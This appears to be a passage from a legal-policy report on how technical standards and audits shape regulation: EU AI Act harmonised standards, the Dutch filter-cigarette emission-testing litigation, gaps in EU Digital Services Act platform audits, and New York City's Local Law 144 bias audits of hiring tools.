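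A provider can prove compliance without following the standard. In most high-risk uses outside regulated products, the provider carries out the check itself, so there is no audit in the strict sense. A provider of a biometric system, such as face recognition, can do this only if it follows the harmonised standards in full. Otherwise it must hire a notified body, a testing firm that a member state has approved. The contents of a standard can therefore determine whether an outsider examines the system.

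If the standards are late or don't adequately address fundamental rights, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", which create the same presumption of conformity.

Under the EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object to a standard by explaining in detail why it does not entirely satisfy the requirements it is supposed to cover. After consulting a committee of national officials, the Commission can keep the standard's reference in the Official Journal, restrict it or withdraw it. The AI Act also requires the Commission to start this procedure itself if a national authority acts against an unsafe system and blames a shortcoming in the standard, and the Commission agrees. Companies and campaign groups cannot file an objection, so they have to persuade a government or the Parliament to do it.

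Objections to standards can fail even when a government pursues them for years. In 2015 Germany objected that EU standards for several building products, including sports flooring, did not deal properly with emissions of dangerous substances. The Commission declined Germany's requests. Germany sued, and the Court of Justice dismissed its final appeal in 2020.

### The AI standards are late

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, by the end of April 2025. They missed the deadline. In October 2025 they adopted emergency measures, such as letting the committee skip the final vote on a draft that had already passed a vote after public consultation, and aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. The first draft reached public consultation that month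 and covered quality management, meaning the provider's internal procedures. A finished standard has no legal effect until the Commission has assessed it and published its reference.

The committee could not simply copy existing international standards. The Commission's research centre warned in 2024 that these mostly address risks to the organisation using AI, whereas the Act protects the health, safety and rights of other people. A company could therefore follow such a standard carefully without examining the harms the Act covers.

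The missing standards were the main official reason for delaying the high-risk duties, which were due to start in August 2026. The Commission argued that companies could not reasonably comply without them. In November 2025 it proposed that the duties begin only once standards or other support were available, with a final deadline in case they never were. The Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. Under the amending law, which took effect in July 2026, the duties begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Fixed dates stop a slow committee from postponing the duties, but providers may have to comply without a standard if the committee is late again.

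### Can a court read a standard?

*James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016) changed the view, long held by many lawyers, that harmonised standards were a private matter for industry. A builder had used crushed stone from Irish Asphalt under the floors of a youth centre in Dublin. The floors and ceilings cracked, and the builder blamed pyrite, a mineral that can swell. The Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it had jurisdiction to interpret the harmonised standard that covered this kind of stone.

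The Court of Justice held that it could interpret the standard. A private body had written it, but at the Commission's request and under its supervision, and the standard had acquired legal effects when the Commission published a reference to it. The standard was therefore "part of the law of the Union", in the words of Johansen's *When the technical meets the political*. The Court also held that the standard did not bind the Irish judges in deciding whether the stone met the terms of the contract. A product can therefore be presumed compliant and still fall short under ordinary sales law.

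The ruling concerned what a standard means. The Court did not decide whether it could strike down a standard for being wrong.

If standards are part of the law, people should be able to read them, but CEN and CENELEC's members sell them and claim copyright. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards on toy safety and on nickel in products that touch the skin. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the General Court upheld the refusal in 2021. In *Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (2024), the Court of Justice overturned both decisions. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people need to know the rules that apply to them and check whether others comply. It did not decide whether copyright can protect standards.

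If someone thinks an AI standard tests the wrong thing, these rulings help them get the text and ask a judge what it means. In the cigarette case, a campaign group took the next step and tried to get a regulator to use a different test.

### The holes in the filter

Since 2014 an EU directive has limited the smoke from one cigarette to 10 milligrams of tar, 1 of nicotine and 10 of carbon monoxide. Article 4(1) requires laboratories to measure these emissions with methods from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The directive defines emissions as the substances released when someone uses the product "as intended".

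Cigarette makers put tiny holes in the filter. In the ISO test, a machine draws 35 millilitres of smoke once a minute with the holes open, so clean air enters and dilutes the smoke. A smoker's lips and fingers cover most of the holes. A stricter method called Canadian Intense tapes the holes shut and draws 55 millilitres every thirty seconds. In June 2018 the RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, reported that every filter cigarette sold in the Netherlands far exceeded the limits when tested this way.

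The Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd, a foundation that campaigns against youth smoking, then asked the Dutch product safety authority, the NVWA, to take the cigarettes off the market. Fourteen other bodies joined the request. The NVWA refused because the cigarettes passed the ISO test and, in its view, the directive allowed no other test.

### What the Court of Justice decided in 2022

The Rotterdam District Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether Article 4(1) was valid. The Court upheld the article in *Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (C-160/20), which its *Filter cigarettes* (2022) summarises. It found the reference to the ISO standards mandatory. It also held that legislators have broad discretion in complex technical matters and may refer to a standards body's work, as long as the reference is clear, precise and predictable.

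The Rotterdam judges had pointed out that the tobacco industry helped to write the ISO standards. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty requires governments to protect health policy from the industry's interests. The Court replied that the treaty does not ban all industry participation, so participation alone could not make the article invalid.

The Court never decided whether the ISO method measured what smokers inhale. Judges assess the validity of EU legislation on the information legislators had when they adopted it, and all the studies the Rotterdam court cited were published after April 2014. Scientists had written about filter holes long before then, so older studies might have forced the Court to discuss the science. The foundation would probably still have lost, given how much discretion the Court allows legislators.

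The campaigners did win on publication. The EU had never published the ISO standards in the Official Journal, and the Court held that unpublished standards do not bind the general public, though they do bind companies that can get the official text from a national standards body. If the ISO method did not bind the foundation, the Rotterdam judges had to decide whether the method in use complied with the rest of the directive. To comply, a method would have to measure what a cigarette releases when used "as intended" and be based on a high level of health protection.

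### Victory in Rotterdam, defeat on appeal

The Rotterdam court first had to decide who could sue. In its judgment of 4 November (Rechtbank Rotterdam, 2022), it accepted only the foundation. It rejected a hospital, a federation of cancer patients' organisations and several associations of doctors because their statutes and activities did not include the health interest that the emission limits protect. Treating smokers or helping people to stop smoking was not enough. One group had lobbied politicians for a ban on tobacco sales, but its statutes mentioned only the interests of cancer patients. The court also rejected Amsterdam's city executive because its public health duties were too general.

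The state argued that it did not matter whether the ISO standards bound the foundation, because the NVWA enforces the limits against tobacco companies, which the standards do bind. The manufacturers' association added that the rule on publication protects people from punishment under laws they could not have read, and that the foundation faced no punishment. It also pointed out that the foundation's preferred method had not been published in the Official Journal either.

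The association's most interesting argument was that legislators had chosen the limit of 10 milligrams of tar on the assumption that laboratories would use the ISO method. If so, a stricter test would have lowered the permitted emissions without any legislator voting for the change.

The foundation proposed a method that a World Health Organization laboratory network adopted in 2012. Like Canadian Intense, this method closes the holes, and anyone can download it for free. ISO adopted an equivalent method in 2018, but the directive still referred to ISO's older methods.

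The Rotterdam court found that the ISO method did not comply with the directive and ordered the NVWA to enforce the limits. It refused to choose a replacement method because, according to DutchNews.nl (2022), the judges held that this was the European Commission's job. The NVWA therefore had to enforce the limits with no approved way to measure compliance. The NVWA, the government, the tobacco companies and the foundation all appealed.

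Meanwhile, *Een vergelijking tussen de WHO Intense-methode en de ISO methode* reported that in tests the NVWA commissioned, three brands met the nicotine limit under the WHO method and none met the limits for tar or carbon monoxide.

The Dutch appeal court for trade and industry asked the Court of Justice the narrower question of whether the foundation could still rely on the lack of publication if it had read the standards. According to Génération sans tabac's *The CJEU questioned on the validity of cigarette emission measurements* (2025), an Advocate General, who advises the Court, thought in 2025 that the foundation could not demand another method but questioned whether an unpublished standard could be legally valid.

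The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 21 April 2026 that people who have had access to the official text cannot demand a different testing method because of the lack of publication. The Court's *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026) explains that access must be general, effective, free of charge and non-discriminatory, and that the EU must bear the cost. CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the ruling, noting that it left copyright unchanged.

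In October 2026 the Dutch appeal court annulled the Rotterdam judgment. Blik op Nieuws' *NVWA hoeft toch niet handhavend op te treden tegen verkoop filtersigaretten* reports that the appeal ruling is final.

The foundation lost partly because it had read the standards for its own case. TabakNee's *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* (2026), an article on the foundation's website, suggests that someone who had not read them might do better. That seems unlikely to work for long, because anyone arguing that a test is bad has to know what the test is, and once the EU provides free access to the standards, few people will be able to claim they lacked it.

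The case took eight years, and the Dutch authorities agreed with the campaigners that the method was inadequate. Throughout that time, the Commission could have updated it under Article 4(3), which lets it adapt the measuring methods to scientific developments. According to TabakNee, the Court's Vice-President said at a 2025 hearing that it would be "scandalous" if the judges had to resolve the contradiction. The foundation now hopes for a change when the EU revises the directive.

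### Who could make the same argument about AI

No court has ruled on whether an AI standard measures the wrong thing. Several kinds of people could raise the question.

| Who | How | What they would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| A member state or the European Parliament | Formal objection | The standard does not entirely satisfy a requirement it is meant to cover |
| A national market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale | Testing a system and acting against its provider | The system breaks the Act even though it follows the standard |
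| A provider that finds the standard unsuitable | Using another method | Its own method meets the Act's requirements |
| A customer who bought a faulty system | A contract claim in a national court | The system was not what the contract promised |
| A campaign group or a person whom the system affected | A complaint to the authority, then a national court | A legal interest in the case, and a requirement that the standard does not cover |

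The campaign group has the hardest task, but its legal position would be better than the Dutch foundation's was. The tobacco directive made the ISO method compulsory, so the NVWA could answer that it had no choice. An AI authority could not say that about a harmonised standard, because the presumption of conformity extends only as far as the standard covers the Act's requirements, and the authority is free to test a system in other ways.

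Suppose a standard lets the provider of a hiring tool report the average error on a set of sample applications. A disability rights group finds that the tool usually rejects people who have long gaps in their CVs because of illness. It complains to the authority, which replies that the tool passed the standard test. The group would need to tie its objection to the text of the Act, as the foundation did with "as intended". It could cite the requirement that testing metrics suit the system's intended purpose and the duty to examine training data for bias. It could then argue that an average error hides the failure the Act is concerned with, so the standard does not cover those requirements and the presumption does not apply.

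The group's lawyers would do better to ask the court to make the authority examine the tool than to ask for a particular replacement test, since even the sympathetic judges in Rotterdam would not choose one. If the case were in the Netherlands, the group should also check its statutes, because a general commitment to helping disabled people might not be enough.

Proving this would be harder for AI than it was for cigarettes. The foundation could cite a legal limit and a public laboratory's measurements that exceeded it. The AI Act contains no maximum error rate, and outsiders can rarely run a hiring tool on thousands of applications. However, a provider could not easily argue, as the cigarette manufacturers did, that a new test would secretly tighten the limit, unless the standard itself set a pass mark based on the old test.

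If a government challenged the Commission's decision on an objection, judges would review it for manifest error, normally on the facts available when the Commission made it. A study published a year later could support a new objection but would do little to show that the original decision was unlawful. Researchers who think a draft AI standard tests the wrong thing therefore have good reason to send their evidence to the committee and the Commission before the standard's reference appears in the Official Journal.

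## What auditors left out of the EU's online platform audits

Most providers of high-risk AI can check their own systems, but the EU's largest online platforms must pay an outside auditor to check them every year. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, requires these audits for services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission had designated 28 such services by the end of August 2026, according to the National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

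The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the DSA, which range from handling complaints to assessing "systemic risks" such as illegal content and harm to minors. The company chooses the auditor and publishes the report. If the result is not fully positive, the company must also publish its response to the auditor's recommendations. The first reports, published in late 2024, are probably the best evidence so far of how private auditors treat a scope set by law.

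### How the Commission fixed the scope

The European Commission set the audit rules in a delegated regulation, which fills in the details of a law under a power granted by the legislature. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires an auditor to cover every duty that applies to the company and to reach "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence. During drafting, the audit firm Forvis Mazars suggested limited assurance for the first round, until auditors and companies shared an understanding of the criteria. The Commission kept the higher level.

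Audit criteria are the standards for judging whether a platform meets each duty. For example, platforms must handle complaints in a timely way, and Facebook defines "timely" as 72 hours, as Holznagel reported in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). The auditor has to base the criteria on benchmarks like this one, which the company uses to monitor itself. The materiality threshold is the point beyond which errors would affect the auditor's conclusion. An auditor might accept one late reply in a hundred but not one in five.

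Audit risk is the risk that the auditor reaches the wrong conclusion. It depends on how likely the company is to break the duty, how likely its internal controls are to miss a problem, and how likely the auditor is to miss it too. The higher these risks, the more evidence the auditor needs.

For each duty, the auditor gives one of three conclusions:

- "positive" if the company complied;
- "positive with comments" if it complied but the auditor questions its benchmarks or recommends improvements;
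- "negative" if it did not comply.

A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so the overall opinion is not very informative. KPMG, itself a DSA auditor, counted 19 negative opinions in the second round, one positive with comments (Snapchat) and one fully positive (the pornography site Stripchat).

An auditor who cannot reach reasonable assurance on a duty must explain why. The regulation does not list acceptable reasons, and it does not make a missing conclusion count against the company. Read literally, it would let an auditor who skipped a dozen duties still give an overall opinion of "positive with comments", as long as no other conclusion was negative.

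### Recommender systems and chatbots

AI comes into these audits mainly through recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what each user sees. Companies must assess how these systems contribute to systemic risks. The regulation also mentions chat functions built on large language models, and its preamble suggests adversarial testing and tests in simulated environments. Auditors can demand access to algorithms, test environments and staff, but they have to test an algorithm only if they have reasonable doubts about the company's compliance or think a test is necessary. Illinois law does not clearly give auditors of frontier developers the same access.

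Generative AI became a routine part of the third round of risk assessments, which companies began publishing in late 2026. According to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), Google added risks from people turning to AI when thinking about suicide, and AliExpress described how AI had made fake reviews harder to detect.

Users of X could ask its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photos, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual risk assessment reports had examined Grok as a risk. Auditors must check whether a company has appropriately identified its risks, so they should notice when a chatbot is missing. But most auditors have examined how companies assess risks and have not looked for risks the companies missed.

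ChatGPT's auditor will have to make a similar decision about whether conversations that involve no web search are in scope. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine because it can search the web. The extra duties apply from January 2027, and the first audit report should be due about a year later.

### Duties without a conclusion

In the first round of audits, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG gave none on six provisions for TikTok. Both firms left out the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, protect minors and give researchers access to public data. EY also left out the tools for reporting illegal content and for complaining about moderation.

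EY said it could not obtain enough evidence for an opinion because the Commission was investigating these matters and might hold "potentially significant contrary evidence". EY also wrote that the company had cooperated fully.

Albert (2025) reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that a coalition of audit firms, including EY, KPMG, Deloitte and BDO, advised auditors to withhold conclusions in many cases on duties under investigation. FTI Consulting, which does not follow this advice, audited X in the first round. X then replaced it with BDO, which audited the same duties.

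| Auditor and platform | Round | Conclusion on assessing and reducing systemic risks | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| EY, Facebook | First | None | Open Commission investigation |
| KPMG, TikTok | First | None | Open Commission investigation |
| FTI, X | First | Negative on the main duties | X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks |
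| BDO, X | Second | None | Open Commission investigation |

FTI audited X while the Commission was already investigating the company, so an open investigation does not make an audit impossible. X's policy is to leave borderline posts up but limit their reach. FTI criticised X for treating this policy only as a safeguard, when it could also be a source of risk. FTI withheld a conclusion on whether X had kept the supporting documents for its risk assessments, because it could not verify that the documents existed. That is a much better reason than an open investigation, since the missing evidence concerned X's own conduct.

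Holznagel argues that the gaps are unlawful. Article 37 contains no exception for duties under investigation, and a company can remove confidential material from the published report without stopping the audit. The auditors' best defense is a provision that lets them omit a conclusion if they explain why, but it is meant for auditors who try and fail to reach reasonable assurance. If auditors could omit a conclusion merely because someone else might hold better evidence, they could avoid assessing any controversial duty. Albert suggests that the firms also worry about liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

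Auditors could have checked some of the skipped duties without secret evidence. In November 2026 Meta made binding commitments to let users report illegal content within two clicks, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. Reporting had previously taken 11 to 20 clicks. EY could have counted them on a phone and left the Commission to decide how many were too many.

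### Conclusions without a yardstick

Where the law had no settled benchmark, auditors usually reached a conclusion using the company's own. In its contract with Meta, EY agreed not to give opinions on legal interpretation and left Meta to define ambiguous terms. For example, the DSA requires platforms to suspend people who "frequently" post obviously illegal content. Holznagel found that Facebook blocks a user's access for 24 hours after seven infringements in a year. He found no instance in which EY told Meta that one of its definitions was inadequate. Illinois's undefined auditing standards could also lead auditors to use companies' own benchmarks.

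Auditors can also interpret the same duty differently without anyone noticing. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how several firms audited eight platforms on the rules for labelling influencers' advertising. The firms appeared to understand the duty differently, but they found all eight platforms compliant.

In its YouTube report, EY declined to give any assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of algorithmic systems, and KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports. EY did compare the documentation and code of YouTube's recommender system with what the company had told the public. But a reader who sees a positive conclusion on YouTube's risk assessment could easily assume that EY had assessed whether the algorithm was safe.

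FTI was more willing to choose a measure. For example, it ran named readability tests to decide whether X's terms were clear. Other auditors could choose measures for many duties too, although a readability score is much easier to defend than a measure of harm to civic debate.

### What companies and the Commission did next

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the open investigation, uncertainty about the law, and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. It then hired BDO for its next audit. X in effect narrowed that audit by choosing a firm that would predictably withhold conclusions, although the DSA does not require a company to keep its auditor and some audit regimes require rotation to protect independence.

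Other companies have kept auditors that criticised them. In the third round, FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub still refused to verify ages across its site, arguing that this would push users towards less safe alternatives.

A company's compliance rate can look better when it leaves out provisions on which the auditor reached no conclusion. After the first round, Meta announced that it fully complied with over 90 per cent of 54 provisions and that five needed adjustment, according to MSPoweruser's *Meta's DSA compliance reached "90%" across 54 evaluated sub-articles*. Full compliance with 49 of 54 provisions is 91 per cent, so the figure seems to exclude the 14 provisions on which EY gave no conclusion. Including them would have lowered the share to about 72 per cent (49 of 68).

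There is little sign that audit findings changed the Commission's inquiries. KPMG traces the Commission's 15 DSA investigations to its own requests for information. Investigations have clearly influenced audits, since auditors stop where the Commission starts. Several later cases also concerned matters on which the audits were silent or favourable:

- In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had not given researchers adequate access to data, according to EU Reporter's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). EY and KPMG had both skipped this duty.
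- In March 2026 it preliminarily found that Stripchat and three other pornography sites had failed to keep minors out, according to The Next Web's *Meta found in breach of EU law* (2026). Stripchat was the only platform with a fully positive audit.
- In May 2026 it fined the shopping site Temu €200 million over its risk assessment, as Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026) recounts. Temu had not published an audit report by December 2025, when its first was expected.

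The Commission may still have read FTI's findings on X, which overlap with its own investigation, but it has not said whether it used them. When Albert wrote in December 2025, the Commission had also not said whether auditors may withhold conclusions on duties under investigation. It does value audits it can direct. In October 2026 it accepted Temu's plan to fix its risk assessment on condition that an independent external auditor check the results, according to Fakti's *EC* (2026).

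The EU courts cannot annul an auditor's refusal to reach a conclusion, because the auditor is a private firm and its report is not an EU act. The Commission could fine the platform, which must have all its duties audited every year. But the platform may not interfere with the auditor's conclusions, so it would have a good defence unless it had chosen the firm to avoid such conclusions. The simplest solution would be for the Commission to tell auditors what to cover. If it does, the form of its instructions will matter, as two rulings on a different part of the DSA show.

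### Why Meta and TikTok won their fee cases

Large platforms pay the Commission a yearly fee for supervising them, and the DSA requires the fee to be proportionate to each platform's number of users. The companies counted their users in different ways, and some kept their figures or methods confidential. For the 2023 fees, the Commission therefore made its own estimates with data from two analytics firms. It attached the method to the decision it sent each company, and Meta and TikTok both sued.

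The General Court annulled the decisions on 10 September 2025. In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), it accepted that the Commission could use a common method and outside data, but held that the method belonged in a delegated act rather than an implementing act, which applies existing rules. Before the Commission adopts a delegated act under the DSA, it must consult experts from the member states, and the European Parliament or the Council (the member states' governments) can then block the act. The Commission had avoided this scrutiny by attaching the method to individual decisions. eucrim's *Case T-055/24* gives the same ground for the ruling in Meta's case.

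The Court rejected the Commission's claim that the attachment merely explained its reasoning, because the document's wording, content and length showed that it was a general method for all providers. The Commission also argued that its existing delegated regulation covered the point, but that regulation only listed three possible sources of user numbers. The DSA required a "detailed methodology", and counting users was an essential part of that methodology.

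The companies' gain was limited. The Court did not decide whether the estimates were accurate, and it kept the fees in force for up to 12 months after the judgment became final so that the Commission could correct the legal form. A spokesperson told Insurance Journal (2025) that the Commission would put the calculation in a delegated act.

### The same argument against an audit scope

The DSA lets the Commission set audit methods by delegated act, and Regulation 2024/436 is a delegated act, so its form is correct. The Commission would run a risk if it filled the gaps by a quicker route than a delegated act.

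Suppose the Commission decides that X's next auditor must test Grok. It sends X a binding decision with a 30-page annex on how auditors should test chatbots, and sends the same annex to every other platform with a chatbot. X could argue that the annex is a general audit method and belongs in a delegated act. The decision would be easier to defend if it dealt only with Grok and relied on a specific enforcement power, such as the one the Commission used for Temu. The Commission could also publish the annex as non-binding guidance, but auditors could then ignore it.

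Whether the Commission used the right type of act is a legal question, so the company would not have to prove a manifest error. But winning may only delay the tests, since the Commission could adopt them again in the right form.

Someone who wants wider audits could argue the reverse, that Regulation 2024/436 is not detailed enough because it leaves the criteria to the companies' own benchmarks. The fee rulings offer some support, but the DSA requires the Commission to set a detailed method for fees, while it only allows the Commission to make rules for audits. The platforms would find it easiest to bring a case, but they have little reason to ask for stricter criteria.

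Meta and TikTok's argument could also arise under the EU AI Act. The Commission may set the procedure for its own evaluations of general-purpose models in an implementing act, as it has done. But it needs a delegated act to change the computing threshold for systemic risk or to supplement the benchmarks for identifying models with that risk. If it introduced a new capability benchmark in an annex to a decision about one model, then applied it to every provider, the argument would apply almost exactly.

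## How New York City and California narrowed audit duties by rulemaking

The European Commission wrote the rules for the EU's platform audits. New York City's council and California's voters also each left the details of an audit to an agency. Each agency published several drafts and revised them after public comment, and each final rule requires less than the law's wording allowed.

### What the City Council left open

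Local Law 144 bars employers in New York City from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job candidates or staff seeking promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates ten business days before using the tool.

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) defines automated employment decision tools as software that uses machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to issue a score, classification or recommendation that "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. The audit "shall include but not be limited to" a test of disparate impact on groups defined by sex, race and ethnicity. Disparate impact means that a practice produces much worse results for one group, whether or not anyone intended it. The words "not be limited to" left room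 for audits to also check for bias against older or disabled candidates.

The Council left it to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) to define "substantially assist" and set a formula for the test. The agency published two drafts, both titled *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022), in September and December. It adopted the final rule in April 2023 and began enforcing the law that July.

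### Which changes DCWP made, and who wanted them

DCWP narrowed the audit duty most in its first draft, before the public had commented. Under that draft, a tool would "substantially assist" a decision only if the employer relied on its output alone, gave the output more weight than any other criterion, or used it to "overrule or modify" a human conclusion. In the comments on the draft, published on DCWP's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022), the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) objected that an employer could give two tools equal weight and audit neither. DCWP kept the test and later narrowed it further by deleting "or modify".

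| Question | First draft | Final rule | What commenters wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which uses of a tool count? | Sole basis, heaviest criterion, or used to "overrule or modify" a conclusion | The same, without "or modify" | Vendors wanted narrower definitions; the NYCLU wanted a broader one |
| What is machine learning? | Three conditions, including refinement with training and testing data or cross-validation | The refinement condition is gone, so more software counts | Mike Fetzer, a frequent commenter, wanted a narrower definition |
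| Who may audit? | Anyone not involved in using or developing the tool | Nobody who works for the employer or vendor, or has a financial interest in either | Fetzer pointed out that a vendor's own staff could qualify |
| Which groups does the auditor compare? | Sex and race combined, but only in an example | Sex, race and ethnicity, and their combinations, each separately | Holistic AI, a firm that works on AI auditing, asked whether combinations were compulsory |
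| How does the auditor compare scores? | By average score | By the share of each group above the median | Holistic AI warned that averages can mislead |
| What about very small groups? | No exception | The auditor may exclude a group below 2 per cent of the data | Holistic AI, the NYCLU and the audit firm Parity warned about small samples |

DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) names no commenter and attributes the changes only to issues raised by the public, including employers, law firms, developers and advocacy groups. The table therefore matches requests to changes by their content and timing.

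*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) analysed 46 comments from the January 2023 round. Vendors and hiring platforms generally thought the law too broad, while civil society groups feared that employers would use the "substantially assist" test to declare themselves exempt. Some interviewees also blamed lobbying by vendors and large employers for the narrow definition. Some of the researchers had filed comments on the civil society side.

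DCWP did not grant industry every request. NYU Langone Health, which had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in a year, asked twice for a health care exemption and did not get one. DCWP also did not adopt the NYCLU's most ambitious request, that auditors examine a tool's training data, its effects by age and disability, and whether the traits it measured mattered for the job. DCWP wrote that an audit must include certain calculations "at a minimum", so an auditor can do more, but an employer that pays only for those calculations has complied.

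### The arithmetic of a bias audit

The final rule uses three measures:

- selection rate = people in the group whom the tool selects ÷ people in the group who applied;
- scoring rate = people in the group who score above the median of all candidates ÷ people in the group whom the tool scores;
- impact ratio = the group's rate ÷ the rate of the group with the highest rate.

Auditors calculate impact ratios from selection rates for tools that choose or classify people, and from scoring rates for tools that score them. Under a federal rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, an impact ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination and is a reason to investigate further. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

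DCWP's own example has 2,571 applicants of known sex and race. These are four of its fourteen combined groups:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Hispanic or Latino women | 190 | 82 | 43.2% | 0.827 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

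The 17 women in the last row make up 0.7 per cent of the applicants, so the auditor may leave out their impact ratio, the only one in the example below 0.8. The exclusion is reasonable because selecting one more of them would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The auditor must justify the exclusion and publish the group's numbers, so a reader could still work out the ratio.

A percentage is an odd cut-off, though, because the reliability of a ratio depends mainly on how many people it covers. If an auditor pooled a million applications from several employers, the rule would let the auditor exclude a group of 19,000, which is easily large enough for reliable statistics.

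DCWP also made a mistake in the example. Its table for race alone shows 204 of 408 Hispanic applicants selected, an impact ratio of 0.97, but adding up the Hispanic men and women in the combined table gives 172 of 395, a ratio of 0.84. The mistake was in the December draft, and DCWP did not correct it after a round of public comment.

The median is a poor benchmark for scores. Suppose a tool scores ten men and ten women. Five men get 95 and five get 40, while five women get 70 and five get 40. The median is 55 and half of each group scores above it, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1. But an employer who interviews only people scoring above 90 would see five men and no women. The averages in DCWP's first draft would have given a ratio of 0.81, which is better but still above the four-fifths threshold. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144*, a paper from Holistic AI,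 that neither measure can reliably detect bias because both ignore how scores differ across the whole range.

Parity raised two other problems in its comments. A tool that rates people at random would look fair, since it treats every group equally badly. And a tool that is fair in rating nurses but biased against women in engineering could pass if the auditor combined the results for both jobs.

### How few employers published audits

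In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and checked 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The researchers could not tell whether a missing report was a violation, a situation they call "null compliance." An employer without a report might not use a covered tool, might have decided that its tool fell outside the definition, or might have done an audit without publishing it.

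Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers also have good reason not to post bad results. A discrimination case could cost them much more than the maximum penalty for non-compliance, which is $547,500 a year according to the study.

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Vendors often resisted handing over data, and one auditor said that a dishonest colleague could "very easily pick rows" that made a client look good. One client had no data on gender and assumed an even split, although the rules prohibit guessing candidates' demographic details. Some employers had another department do the audit and called it independent. The researchers sent 42 invitations and could not recruit every auditor with a published report, so the interviews don't establish how common these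 problems are.

They found 19 audits, five of them from vendors that the law does not cover. Gerchick et al. (2025) later collected all the reports they could find by early November 2024, 44 reports covering 116 bias audits. That is still very few for a city with many thousands of employers.

### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of DCWP's enforcement. It covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how DCWP handled complaints and checked compliance. His staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, where DCWP had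 found one, according to a compliance vendor's guide, RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

DCWP relies on complaints, which is a poor way to enforce a law about hidden software. Candidates often do not know that AI has screened them, according to the Comptroller's summary, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. DCWP also struggled to spot violations when employers disclosed nothing.

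The Comptroller examined how well DCWP enforced the existing law. He made 13 recommendations but had no power to change the city's definition of a tool. His staff also faced the same obstacle as the student investigators, which is probably why they described the instances they found as only "potential" non-compliance. Even if DCWP followed every recommendation, an employer that gave a tool's score 49 per cent of the weight and an interview 51 per cent would still need no audit unless it used the score to overrule people.

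The New York City Council's later *Local Law 25* (2026) orders a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools affect employees, but it does not change the audit.

### Could a New York court have widened the audit?

Nobody appears to have sued the city over the scope of the audit. Such a suit would usually be an Article 78 proceeding, in which a New York judge decides whether an agency exceeded its powers, made an error of law or acted arbitrarily. Challengers generally have four months to file, so the deadline to contest the rule itself passed in 2023.

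The NYCLU had a basis for a legal challenge, because it had told DCWP that the definition went beyond the law's meaning. Much would have depended on whether the court deferred to DCWP's reading. In *Kurcsics v. Merchants Mutual* (1980), a car insurance dispute, New York's highest court explained that judges defer to an agency when a statute's meaning depends on the agency's expertise, but not when the question is only what the words mean. In ordinary English, a score that counts for 49 per cent of a decision "substantially assists" it. The city would have replied that the Council expected DCWP to turn a vague phrase into a test that employers could apply. It could also have cited the "at a minimum" wording to show that the rule leaves room for wider audits.

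An employer that thought the rule too broad could have relied on *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), in which the same court struck down a health agency's smoking restrictions because the agency had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. That argument would have been harder to make here because the Council had clearly ordered a bias audit. An employer facing a penalty could still try to raise such objections in its defence.

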